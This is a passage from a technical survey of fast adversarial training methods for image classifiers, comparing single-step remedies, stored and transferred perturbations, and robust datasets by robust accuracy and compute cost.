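With ε = 8 and α = 10, this is about 7. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so the single step is more accurate. With α = 16, the formula gives exactly 8, the same as plain FGSM, which would explain why that run collapsed.

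When both runs stopped early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost matching the 45.6% of the random-start method. However, training with smaller perturbations covers less of the region in which the attacker can move. At ε = 16/255, the random-start method with early stopping reached 22.2%, while PGD-10 reached 30.7%.

### Larger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevent the collapse with larger perturbations, which is hard to square with the explanation based on size. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a step of size ε from there, and leaves out the clipping. A pixel can therefore change by as much as 3ε during training, though tests still use the bound ε.

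Clipping would cancel much of the gradient step when the noise is this large. Suppose ε is 8 and the noise has raised a pixel by 12. If the gradient step adds another 8, the total is 20, and clipping reduces it to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also give 8, so the gradient step has no effect on that pixel. Without clipping, every pixel gets the full step. De Jorge and colleagues measured the effect of clipping over whole images and found that it made the perturbations more like plain noise.

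"Make Some Noise", the paper that introduced N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation, similar to random crops, and not as part of the attack. Its plots of the loss after training show a smooth surface for N-FGSM and a distorted one for plain FGSM. The paper interprets this as a sign that strong noise smooths the loss, but it doesn't fully explain why the noise prevents collapse.

N-FGSM needs no more passes than plain single-step training, but it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Teymourian and colleagues measured 79.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.6% for the method of Wong and colleagues.

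### Gradient alignment

GradAlign, the remedy in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, penalises the bending itself. It compares the pixel gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η inside the bound, and adds a penalty to the loss when they point in different directions:

$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear within the bound and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It drops sharply during a collapse.

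GradAlign's penalty contains gradients, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires backpropagating through a backward pass. De Jorge and colleagues report that training with GradAlign takes three times as much compute as plain FGSM training. If an epoch of plain FGSM takes as much compute as two ordinary epochs, an epoch with GradAlign takes as much as about six, which by the K+1 rule matches 5-step PGD training. They found that N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the compute.

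### An adaptive step from a gradient already computed

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack step when the loss surface starts to curve. It estimates the curvature from two gradients with respect to the pixels. The attack computes the first, g, at the random start. The second, g′, comes from the backward pass of the weight update, extended by one layer to reach the pixels. As in free training, this extension adds very little computation.

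Let p be the sign of g, the direction of the attack. The loss rises along p with slope ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and slope pᵀg′ at the end. If the ratio v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is close to 1, the loss is still rising as fast as before and a long step is safe. If it is well below 1, the slope is flattening out, and a longer step could pass the peak. For a quadratic loss, the slope reaches zero at a distance of α/(1 − v). SORA uses a version of this formula:

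$$\alpha^{*}=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

SORA uses the constant 0.02, about 5/255, in place of the actual step size to keep the estimate stable. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its maximum until the slope has fallen by about a third. SORA then picks a separate random step between 0 and α* for each colour channel of each pixel, so the average step is at most ε. It also leaves out the clipping.

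The program obtains g′ only after it has attacked the batch, so it applies the new step size to the next batch and smooths v with a running average. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the weights change little in one update and that a collapse affects all images at once.

The angle between the same two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, its cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a gap became visible between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD.

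On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so adapting it had little effect. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes, fixing the step lowered accuracy under a 10-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%. Restoring the clipping instead lowered it to 34.1%. Replacing the random steps with a uniform one changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, although Teymourian and colleagues consider varied step sizes important for preventing collapse.

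The following table gives their robust accuracies under AutoAttack. The cost is the number of passes relative to plain single-step training, and the figure for GradAlign is an estimate by de Jorge and colleagues. The networks are PreAct ResNet-18s unless noted. The bound is 8/255, except for TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, where it is 3/255.

| Method | Cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, wide network | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
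|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1× | 42.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1× | 44.0% | 45.3% | 48.2% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | 3× | 42.5% | 43.6% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| SORA | 1× | 43.8% | 45.0% | 47.1% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 1.5× | 42.3% | 42.7% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 5.5× | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |

### The hidden cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method isn't fast if it takes several training runs to find settings that work. PGD-10 needs eleven passes per batch, and a single-step method needs two. Six trial runs of the single-step method therefore use more compute than one PGD-10 run. Published training times usually cover only the final run.

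For evidence, they searched for better settings on PathMNIST. Besides N-FGSM and GradAlign, the search included ZeroGrad, which leaves pixels with small gradients unchanged, and ELLE, which penalises curvature using extra forward passes. The table gives accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack:

| Method | Settings tried | Recommended setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.8% | 8.7% |
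| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.7% | 16.4% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.8% | 37.1% |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.5% | 44.2% |
| SORA | 27 | 45.6% | 46.9% |

GradAlign and ZeroGrad failed at every setting tried. N-FGSM did best with half the usual step size, but that setting lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. The seven N-FGSM runs together needed more passes than one PGD-10 run, which reached 54.5% accuracy on PathMNIST.

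The case against ELLE is weaker. One setting gave 43.1% on PathMNIST and 44.3% on CIFAR-10, less than a point below its best CIFAR-10 result, although Teymourian and colleagues say that its good settings for the two datasets don't overlap. Its main drawback is that it takes twice as long as SORA and uses three times as much memory.

Teymourian and colleagues also used a search to choose SORA's settings. They chose two of its three parameters on PathMNIST, because the step never shrank on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Across the 27 combinations they tried on PathMNIST, accuracy ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. SORA's large lead on PathMNIST therefore partly reflects tuning on that dataset.

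Datasets on which they did no tuning are a fairer test, and the results there are mixed. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM 15.5%. SORA's clean accuracy was also almost 8 points higher, though each figure comes from a single run. On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM with its standard settings was about a point ahead. On Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network, N-FGSM led by 16.6% to 14.3%. N-FGSM's standard settings thus failed on only one of the six datasets, but someone training on new data can't know in advance whether they will fail there too.

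Two-step PGD is a simple alternative in that situation. It didn't collapse in any setting Teymourian and colleagues tested, and on PathMNIST it was 5 points more robust than SORA. It needs three passes per batch, so one run takes less compute than two runs of a single-step method.

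## Carrying perturbations over from one epoch to the next

PGD and random-start training both throw away an image's perturbation after the weight update and start again in the next epoch. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues introduced ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), which saves the perturbation and continues from it when the image next comes up. The attack can then take a single step per epoch, because the steps add up over the epochs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, ATTA took just over 2 hours, compared with nearly 34 hours for 10-step PGD training, and its network was more robust to a 20-step attack. Fewer attack steps explain a factor of about five in the speedup, and a shorter training schedule probably explains the remaining factor of three.

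### Why old perturbations still work

A network changes little from one epoch to the next, so an image altered to make last epoch's version fail should usually make the current version fail too. To test this, Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained a network and saved its weights at the end of three consecutive earlier epochs. They attacked each saved version and gave the altered images to the final network. For all three versions, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio of the two networks' error counts on these images and the ratio of their losses were above 0.93. Images made with separately trained networks transferred less well.

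They then tested whether an attack could gain strength across a series of saved networks. The attack took one step on the first network, carried the perturbation to the next network for another step, and so on. Steps computed with old weights strengthened the attack about as much as steps computed with the final weights. On CIFAR-10, single steps over ten epochs produced the same loss as an ordinary 12-step attack on the last network. On MNIST, single steps over 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack.

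The networks in this test had trained on normal PGD attacks, not on accumulated perturbations. In ATTA, the network trains on each stored perturbation before the next step adds to it, which could make the stored part less effective.

### Load, attack, undo, store

ATTA-K, which takes K attack steps per epoch, handles each batch as follows:

1. Load the images and their stored perturbations.
2. Pick a random crop and flip for each image, and apply the same ones to its perturbation.
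3. Take K attack steps from there, keeping the total change within ε of the clean image.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the crop and flip on the perturbation, and store it.
6. Every few epochs, replace all stored perturbations with small random noise.

For K = 1, the perturbation of an image x changes from one epoch to the next according to

$$\delta \leftarrow T^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(T\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(\theta,\,T(x+\delta),\,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

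where T is that epoch's crop and flip, and the gradient is with respect to the cropped image.

Random augmentation would make a stored perturbation useless in later epochs unless it is realigned with each new version of the image. On CIFAR-10, ATTA pads each 32×32 image with a four-pixel border, crops a random 32×32 window and mirrors half of the crops. This gives 162 possible versions of every image, so two epochs rarely use the same one. A perturbation computed for one version would be several pixels out of place, or mirrored, on the next. ATTA therefore stores a perturbation for the whole padded image, and pixels outside the current window keep their older values.

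Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this step, which they call inverse data augmentation, with ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 82.5% | 41.6% |
| Augmentation, perturbation not realigned | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Augmentation, perturbation realigned | 85.7% | 51.0% |

The high clean accuracy in the second row suggests that the misaligned perturbations were weak attacks, so that training was closer to ordinary training.

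Early in training the weights change quickly, so perturbations from those epochs soon become useless. Zheng and colleagues therefore reset them every ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Each reset temporarily weakens the attack, because ATTA-1, with its step of 0.015, takes about two epochs to move a pixel's perturbation from zero to the bound.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, developed nearly the same method and studied how long to wait between resets. They measured the success of an ordinary iterative attack after each step. On adversarially trained networks, the attack had reached 80% to 90% of its final success by the time a pixel could first reach the bound, and further steps added little. They therefore recommend resetting well after that point, so that most epochs use strong attacks. Their CIFAR-10 setting,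 a step of ε/2 and a reset every ten epochs, is almost identical to ATTA's. Compared with 7-step training, this setting cut training time by 76%, from 30.9 hours to 7.4, and lowered accuracy under a 20-step attack from 46.8% to 43.7%.

The usual TRADES attack perturbs an image to move the network's output away from its prediction on the clean image. That prediction changes with the weights, so a perturbation stored from an earlier epoch may no longer move the output away from it. Using an attack loss based on the correct label instead, which stays fixed, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with ATTA-1 from 52.1% to 54.5%.

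### Time and accuracy

Zheng and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with both the standard adversarial loss and TRADES:

| Loss | Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PGD-10 | 2,027 | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| Standard | ATTA-1 | 134 | 85.7% | 51.0% |
| Standard | ATTA-3 | 267 | 85.4% | 52.6% |
| Standard | ATTA-10 | 690 | 83.8% | 54.3% |
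| TRADES | PGD-10 | 2,028 | 84.1% | 56.6% |
| TRADES | ATTA-1 | 199 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| TRADES | ATTA-3 | 320 | 84.2% | 56.4% |
| TRADES | ATTA-10 | 752 | 83.7% | 57.3% |

ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per batch as PGD-10 but finished training in a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for 40 epochs and ran PGD with its original code and recommended settings, so the different training schedules probably explain the gap. Cutting ATTA's attack steps from ten to one made training 5.1 times faster, close to the 4.6 times expected from the number of passes.

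On MNIST at ε = 0.3, ATTA saved time only by taking fewer steps. ATTA-1 reached 96.3% robust accuracy in 297 seconds, while PGD-40 reached 96.2% in 3,933 seconds. With 40 steps per epoch, ATTA took 4,650 seconds, longer than PGD-40. ATTA-1 takes one step per epoch, and the step size was 0.01, so a perturbation needed about 30 of the 60 epochs to reach the full bound. The network therefore trained mostly on attacks weaker than the bound allowed for the first half of training, yet it ended up as robust as the PGD network.

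Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ATTA-2 at ε = 2/255. Training for 20 epochs took 97 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the model reached 60.7% accuracy on clean images and 43.6% under a 50-step attack. Free training needed about 200 GPU-hours on different hardware for similar robust accuracy, while the random-start method of Wong and colleagues needed only about 48.

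ATTA's lead over PGD in robust accuracy did not hold up in a later comparison. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, retrained several methods and tested them with AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The last row is their own method, ATAS:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Hours | CIFAR-10, wide network | Hours | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hours (two GPUs) |
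|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 46.0% | 1.23 | 51.3% | 8.49 | – | – |
| Random start | 43.0% | 0.22 | 0.0% | 1.67 | 43.6% | 115.0 |
| ATTA | 42.5% | 0.30 | 46.8% | 1.70 | 45.0% | 111.7 |
| ATAS | 45.4% | 0.30 | 48.7% | 1.63 | 46.0% | 120.4 |

On the wide network, ATTA was five times faster than PGD-10, as expected from the number of steps, but 4.4 points less robust. Starting from stored perturbations instead of random ones made no useful difference on ResNet-18. It helped more on the wide network, where the random-start run underwent catastrophic overfitting.

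ATAS combines ATTA's stored perturbations with a separate step size for each image. Huang and colleagues found that images with large pixel gradients are the first to show the distorted loss surface that accompanies a collapse. ATAS therefore keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient norm and sets the step to γ/(c + √v), where γ and c are constants. The attack has already computed the gradient, so this needs no extra pass. An image with a small step could never reach much of the allowed region from a fresh random start, but stored perturbations let small steps accumulate over several epochs and reach it.

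### Starting from past gradients

In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at the idea of using stored perturbations by studying why single-step training collapses. During training on CIFAR-10, the success rate of the training attacks dropped sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with a random start, and the models lost their robustness at the same time. Training with two-step PGD did not collapse. The second PGD step is in effect FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial, so Jia and colleagues looked for a way to get such a starting point without computing an extra gradient.

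Their method, FGSM-PGI, comes in three versions:

- FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, much like ATTA-1 but without realigning it.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a running sum of the signs of the image's past gradients and uses the sign of that sum to update the starting point.

All three add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting perturbation, δ₀, and at the final one:

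$$\lambda\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta_0)\|_2^2$$

This extra term accounts for much of the method's success. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack of each run's best version on CIFAR-10:

| Starting perturbation | Without the extra term (51 minutes) | With it (73 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Previous epoch | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| Past gradients | 44.0% | 49.0% |

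PGD training reached 48.7% robust accuracy in 265 minutes. With a random start and no extra term, robust accuracy fell to zero by the end of the 110 epochs, while it stayed above 42% with all three stored starts. The stored starts prevented collapse in these runs without lengthening training. But the extra term also prevented collapse with a random start, and the best stored start improved on that result by only 2.2 points.

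FGSM-MEP's running sum should have no effect at the published setting. The sum follows m ← μm + g, where g is the sign of the newest gradient and μ is 0.3. The past terms together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 0.43, while the newest contributes 1. The sum therefore always has the same sign as the newest gradient, unless that gradient is exactly zero. By these formulas FGSM-MEP is the same method as FGSM-EP, so its one-point lead probably comes from variation between runs or a detail of the code.

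Jia and colleagues also give a proof that their starting points lead to faster convergence. It assumes that the total length of the attack step, over all pixels, is at most ε. A step that moves thousands of pixels by nearly ε each is far longer than that, so the proof barely applies to the actual method.

The ImageNet experiments used only FGSM-BP, because the other two versions need too much memory. At ε = 4, FGSM-BP reached 34.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack after 63.7 hours of training on eight processors, compared with 32.7% after 44.5 hours for a random start. At ε = 8, FGSM-BP reached 14.3%, while the network trained with a random start ended at zero.

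### Perturbations shared between images

FGSM-BP does nearly as well as the versions that match each perturbation to its own image, which suggests that the match matters less than it seems. In *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Pan, Li and Yao explain this by arguing that ignoring augmentation makes FGSM-PGI's stored perturbations universal, meaning that each one works on a whole set of inputs, in this case an image and its augmented versions. The perturbation stored for an image has collected gradients from many crops and flips of that image.

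When perturbations were moved from original CIFAR-10 images to augmented copies, those from FGSM and PGD lost much of their effect. Perturbations from FGSM-PGI worked about equally well on the originals and the copies, and were more effective on the copies than those from FGSM or PGD.

A perturbation that works for many versions of one image may also work for different images. Pan and colleagues built FGSM-UAP on this idea. It shares starting perturbations across the training set and updates them with every batch. They tried using a single perturbation for all images, one per class, and a set of 50 from which a small network picks one based on the image's features. All three variants keep the extra loss term from FGSM-PGI. Picking from the set takes one more forward pass per batch.

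| Method on CIFAR-10 | Perturbations stored | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | One per image | 49.0% |
| FGSM-UAP, single | 1 | 48.7% |
| FGSM-UAP, per class | 10 | 48.8% |
| FGSM-UAP, by features | 50 | 49.2% |

A single shared perturbation was thus almost as useful as 50,000 individual ones. The single-step attack seems to need a starting point that already raises the loss somewhat, and a generic pattern can provide that.

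### How much there is to store

Individual perturbations take one number for every colour channel of every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these, and an ImageNet image at the usual training size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528:

| Training set | Images | Numbers stored | At 32 bits each | At 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 154 million | 0.6 GB | 0.15 GB |
| CIFAR-10, padded to 40×40 | 50,000 | 240 million | 1.0 GB | 0.24 GB |
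| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 193 billion | 771 GB | 193 GB |
| ImageNet, perturbations shrunk to 32×32 | 1.28 million | 3.9 billion | 15.7 GB | 3.9 GB |

CIFAR-10 perturbations fit easily in a graphics processor's memory. FGSM-MEP stores two numbers for each channel of each pixel, its starting point and its running sum, which take up about 1.2 GB in total. This agrees with Pan and Yao's measurements of peak memory, which were 2.54 GB for FGSM-PGI and 1.40 GB for FGSM-UAP, a difference of 1.14 GB. The two methods' robust accuracies were less than a point apart.

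Full-size ImageNet perturbations do not fit in a processor's memory, and the program has to read and write each one in every epoch. At 32 bits per value, a 20-epoch run would move about 31 terabytes. Huang and colleagues found that loading from disk slowed training too much, so they shrank each perturbation to 32×32, kept it in memory and enlarged it again before the next attack. Each stored value then covers a block of 7×7 pixels. ATTA still produced more robust models than random-start training on ImageNet, which again suggests that the starting point doesn't need fine detail.

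### When each example comes up only once

Storing a perturbation for each image helps only if training revisits that image. With one attack step per epoch, the perturbation starts from noise in the first epoch and accumulates at most as many steps as there are epochs. If training lasts a single epoch, ATTA-1 is therefore single-step training with the added work of reading and writing perturbations.

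Researchers usually make fewer passes over larger datasets, and with billions of examples a model may see most of them only once. Storage also grows with the dataset. Perturbations for a billion images at ImageNet's size would take up about 150 terabytes at 8 bits per number. On larger datasets, the model also goes through more weight updates before each perturbation is reused. With batches of 128, an epoch has about 390 updates on CIFAR-10 and about 10,000 on ImageNet, so perturbations that transfer well between neighbouring epochs on a small dataset may not do so on a large one.

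FGSM-BP and FGSM-UAP avoid these limits because every batch updates their starting perturbations, even if its images are new. In principle they could work in a single epoch, but the published runs lasted 90 to 110 epochs.

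## Attacks computed in advance on other models

ATTA's stored perturbations come from earlier versions of the network being trained. Perturbations made for a different network often work too, and because that network stays fixed, they can be computed before training starts. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers partly on such attacks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Their best network mislabelled 27.0% of test images under the worst attack transferred from other networks, compared with 34.5% after ordinary single-step training. The method gave little protection against multi-step attacks on the network itself.

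### Separating the attack from the model

Single-step training can distort the loss surface instead of making the network robust, because the same weights determine both the network's predictions and the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this distortion in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. A one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% against the adversarially trained version. One-step examples computed on Inception v4 also fooled the adversarially trained network more often than examples computed on that network itself (36.3% against 26.6%), although knowing a network's weights should help an attacker.

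Training can't weaken an attack computed on a network with fixed weights. Ensemble adversarial training handles each batch as follows:

1. Pick a source at random, either the network in training or one of a few ordinary networks trained beforehand.
2. Attack half of the images with a single step on the source, towards the class that the source considers least likely.
3. Train on the mixed batch of clean and attacked images.

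With two fixed networks, about a third of the batches still use attacks on the network in training.

### The cost with stored and fresh attacks

Let Fₛ be a forward pass of the source, while F still refers to the network in training. A K-step attack on the source takes 2KFₛ. If the program computes it afresh for every batch, the batch takes 3F + 2KFₛ. If it computes each attack once and reuses it for E epochs, the average falls to 3F + 2KFₛ/E. The table assumes that every image is attacked and leaves out the training of the source:

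| Attack | Attack, per batch | Whole batch | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 on the network itself | 20F | 23F | 7.7 |
| PGD-10, fresh, Fₛ = F/10 | 2F | 5F | 1.7 |
| PGD-10, stored for 90 epochs, Fₛ = F | 0.2F | 3.2F | 1.07 |
| One step on the network itself | 2F | 5F | 1.7 |
| One step, fresh, Fₛ = F/10 | 0.2F | 3.2F | 1.07 |
| One step, stored for 90 epochs, Fₛ = F | 0.02F | 3.02F | 1.01 |

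If no trained source is available, training one for the same number of epochs adds 3Fₛ per batch. This doubles the compute needed for ordinary training if the source is of equal size, and increases it by a tenth if the source is the small one.

Stored one-step attacks also take little space, because only the sign of each gradient value has to be saved. At one bit per value, the signs for ImageNet take about 24 gigabytes per source model. But they match only one crop of each image, so random augmentation requires realigning them, as in ATTA.

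A ten-step attack on a small source model takes little compute, but the nine steps after the first may add little. Iterative attacks transfer less reliably than single-step ones, and the strongest transferred attacks in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues used FGSM, a single-step method.

Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradients could be stored, but they recomputed them and so didn't get this saving. Their Inception v3 also took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for single-step training. With half of each batch attacked, single-step training takes 4F per batch. Stored attacks from two fixed networks would lower this to about 3.3F, but over 280 epochs the total would still be a quarter higher than for single-step training. Part of the delay came from using smaller batches to fit all the networks in memory, and stored attacks would make the smaller batches unnecessary.

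### Results on ImageNet

The first Inception v3 was trained with attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. The second was also trained with attacks computed on Inception-ResNet v2. The larger Inception-ResNet v2 was trained with attacks computed on Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2.

For the transferred attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4, ResNet v1 with 50 layers and ResNet v2 with 101. They ran five kinds of attack, including PGD, on each network and on all three combined. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, with the worst of these 20 attacks in the last column:

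| Network | Training | Clean images | One step on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 2 fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 3 fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
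| Inception-ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, 2 fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed network barely changed the error on transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the model being trained, and much less from using a variety of source networks.

The Inception-ResNet v2 also came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers couldn't see the models. It labelled 95.3% of attacked images and 97.9% of clean ones correctly, though the organisers had chosen easy images.

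Tramèr and colleagues report that networks also trained on attacks from other models had error rates similar to those after single-step training alone when attacks on the network itself went beyond a plain single step. The Inception v3 trained only on single-step attacks had error rates of 64.8% against attacks with a random start and 58.3% against two-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that this network failed against 20-step attacks.

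### Why a fixed attack set falls behind

Attacks transfer between separately trained networks because the networks respond to many of the same patterns. A set of attacks computed in advance can therefore cover many of these patterns, and a network that learns to resist those attacks also resists similar ones from new sources.

Each weight update can also make a previously harmless perturbation harmful. PGD training finds such perturbations because it attacks the current weights. A fixed set contains only perturbations that fooled its source models, so the training loss can keep falling while other perturbations within the bound become harmful. Single-step attacks also use the current weights, but they miss weaknesses that take several steps to find.

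Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under a future transferred attack. The bound adds a term to the training error, and this term is small if networks rank in much the same order of robustness under the new attack as under the training attacks. The theorem assumes that the new attack doesn't depend on the network's final weights, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses them.

Ensemble training reduced the distortion of the loss surface. The one-step attack's loss rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three. But less distortion makes the gradients more informative, which also helps an attacker who has the weights. An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the model's confidence scores. The protection is therefore most useful against attackers who can neither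 obtain the model nor query it this way.

### Building a robust dataset

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained network to build an altered copy of CIFAR-10. They then trained new networks on this copy without any attack, so the defence came entirely from the training data.

Their theory describes a network as a combination of features, each a function f of the image. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

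$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Ordinary training uses any useful feature, including fragile ones that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that a network would become robust if only the robust features still predicted the label. They replaced each training image x as follows:

1. Record g(x), the activations of the robust network's second-to-last layer.
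2. Start from another training image, chosen at random.
3. Take 1,000 gradient steps on its pixels to bring its activations close to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label of x.

The random starting image has no connection to the label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should stop being predictive. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with bounds on the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation:

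| Training | Clean | Robust, bound 0.25 | Robust, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The experiment was meant to explain adversarial examples, not to save computation, and it takes a lot of computation. At 2F per step, the 1,000 steps take 2,000F per image, as much as 118 epochs of PGD-7 training. Starting from noise took ten times as many steps. Training the robust network beforehand adds another 1,700F per image for 100 epochs.

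Computing attacks in advance reduces total computation only if they are reused. Each further network trained for 100 epochs saves 1,400F per image compared with PGD-7 training, so the third would offset the initial computation if networks of equal size were equally robust. Compared with single-step training, which takes 5F per batch, each network saves only 200F, and it takes ten networks to offset building the dataset alone.

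### Tests with stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD attacks with up to 2,500 steps, and accuracy at the smaller bound levelled off at about 48%. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, rebuilt the dataset for per-pixel perturbations and added AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. At ε = 8/255, almost nothing was left:

| Network | Robust dataset, 20-step PGD | Robust dataset, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
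|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 52.9% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 25.6% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| VGG11 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% |

This bound allows much larger changes than the original tests did. Moving every pixel by 8/255 produces a change with an overall size of about 1.7, several times the 0.25 and 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. But Tsilivis and colleagues report similar findings for the published dataset under a limit on overall size.

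They trace the misleading PGD results to overconfidence. As training went on, the loss and the pixel gradients shrank towards zero on correctly labelled images, which left PGD without a direction to follow, and grew on mislabelled ones. In adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups.

Their own method, adv-KIP, failed in the same way. It optimises the training images directly for robustness, using a formula that predicts what a very wide network would learn from them. A small convolutional network trained on the result labelled 67.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found that networks trained on robust datasets had limited robustness under AutoAttack, and hardly any when trained without labels.

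Hidden gradients can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-20 did badly even under PGD. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for ResNet-50. When trained on a robust dataset, ResNet-50 kept 42.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% after adversarial training.

To find out what the successful attacks exploited, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks on the same dataset from different random starts. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks barely changed the four networks' average prediction. Most attacks therefore used patterns that all these networks had learned, rather than quirks of one network. When they used the new ResNet-50 to build a second robust dataset, the images looked like those made with an ordinary network.

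Their explanation is that a dataset doesn't determine how a network computes its features. A robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, and ordinary training does not prevent the network from using those. Like a fixed set of attacks, a stored dataset cannot correct weaknesses that develop in the new network.

### Distilled robust datasets

Recent methods aim to make the stored dataset very small as well as robust. Dataset distillation replaces a training set with a small number of synthetic images per class. With 50 images per class, CIFAR-10 shrinks from 50,000 training images to 500, and an epoch takes a hundredth of the computation.

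*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (Lai, Ding et al., 2025) saves a network's weights after every epoch of adversarial training, then adjusts synthetic images until ordinary training on them moves the weights along the same path. With ten images per class, accuracy under a 10-step attack at 4/255 was at first 4.8%, lower than the 5.6% from copying an ordinary training run, because the weights changed too abruptly between epochs for the synthetic images to reproduce. Copying a running average of the weights raised accuracy under attack to 11.9%. With 50 images per class, accuracy was 10.7% under attack and 62.9% on clean images.

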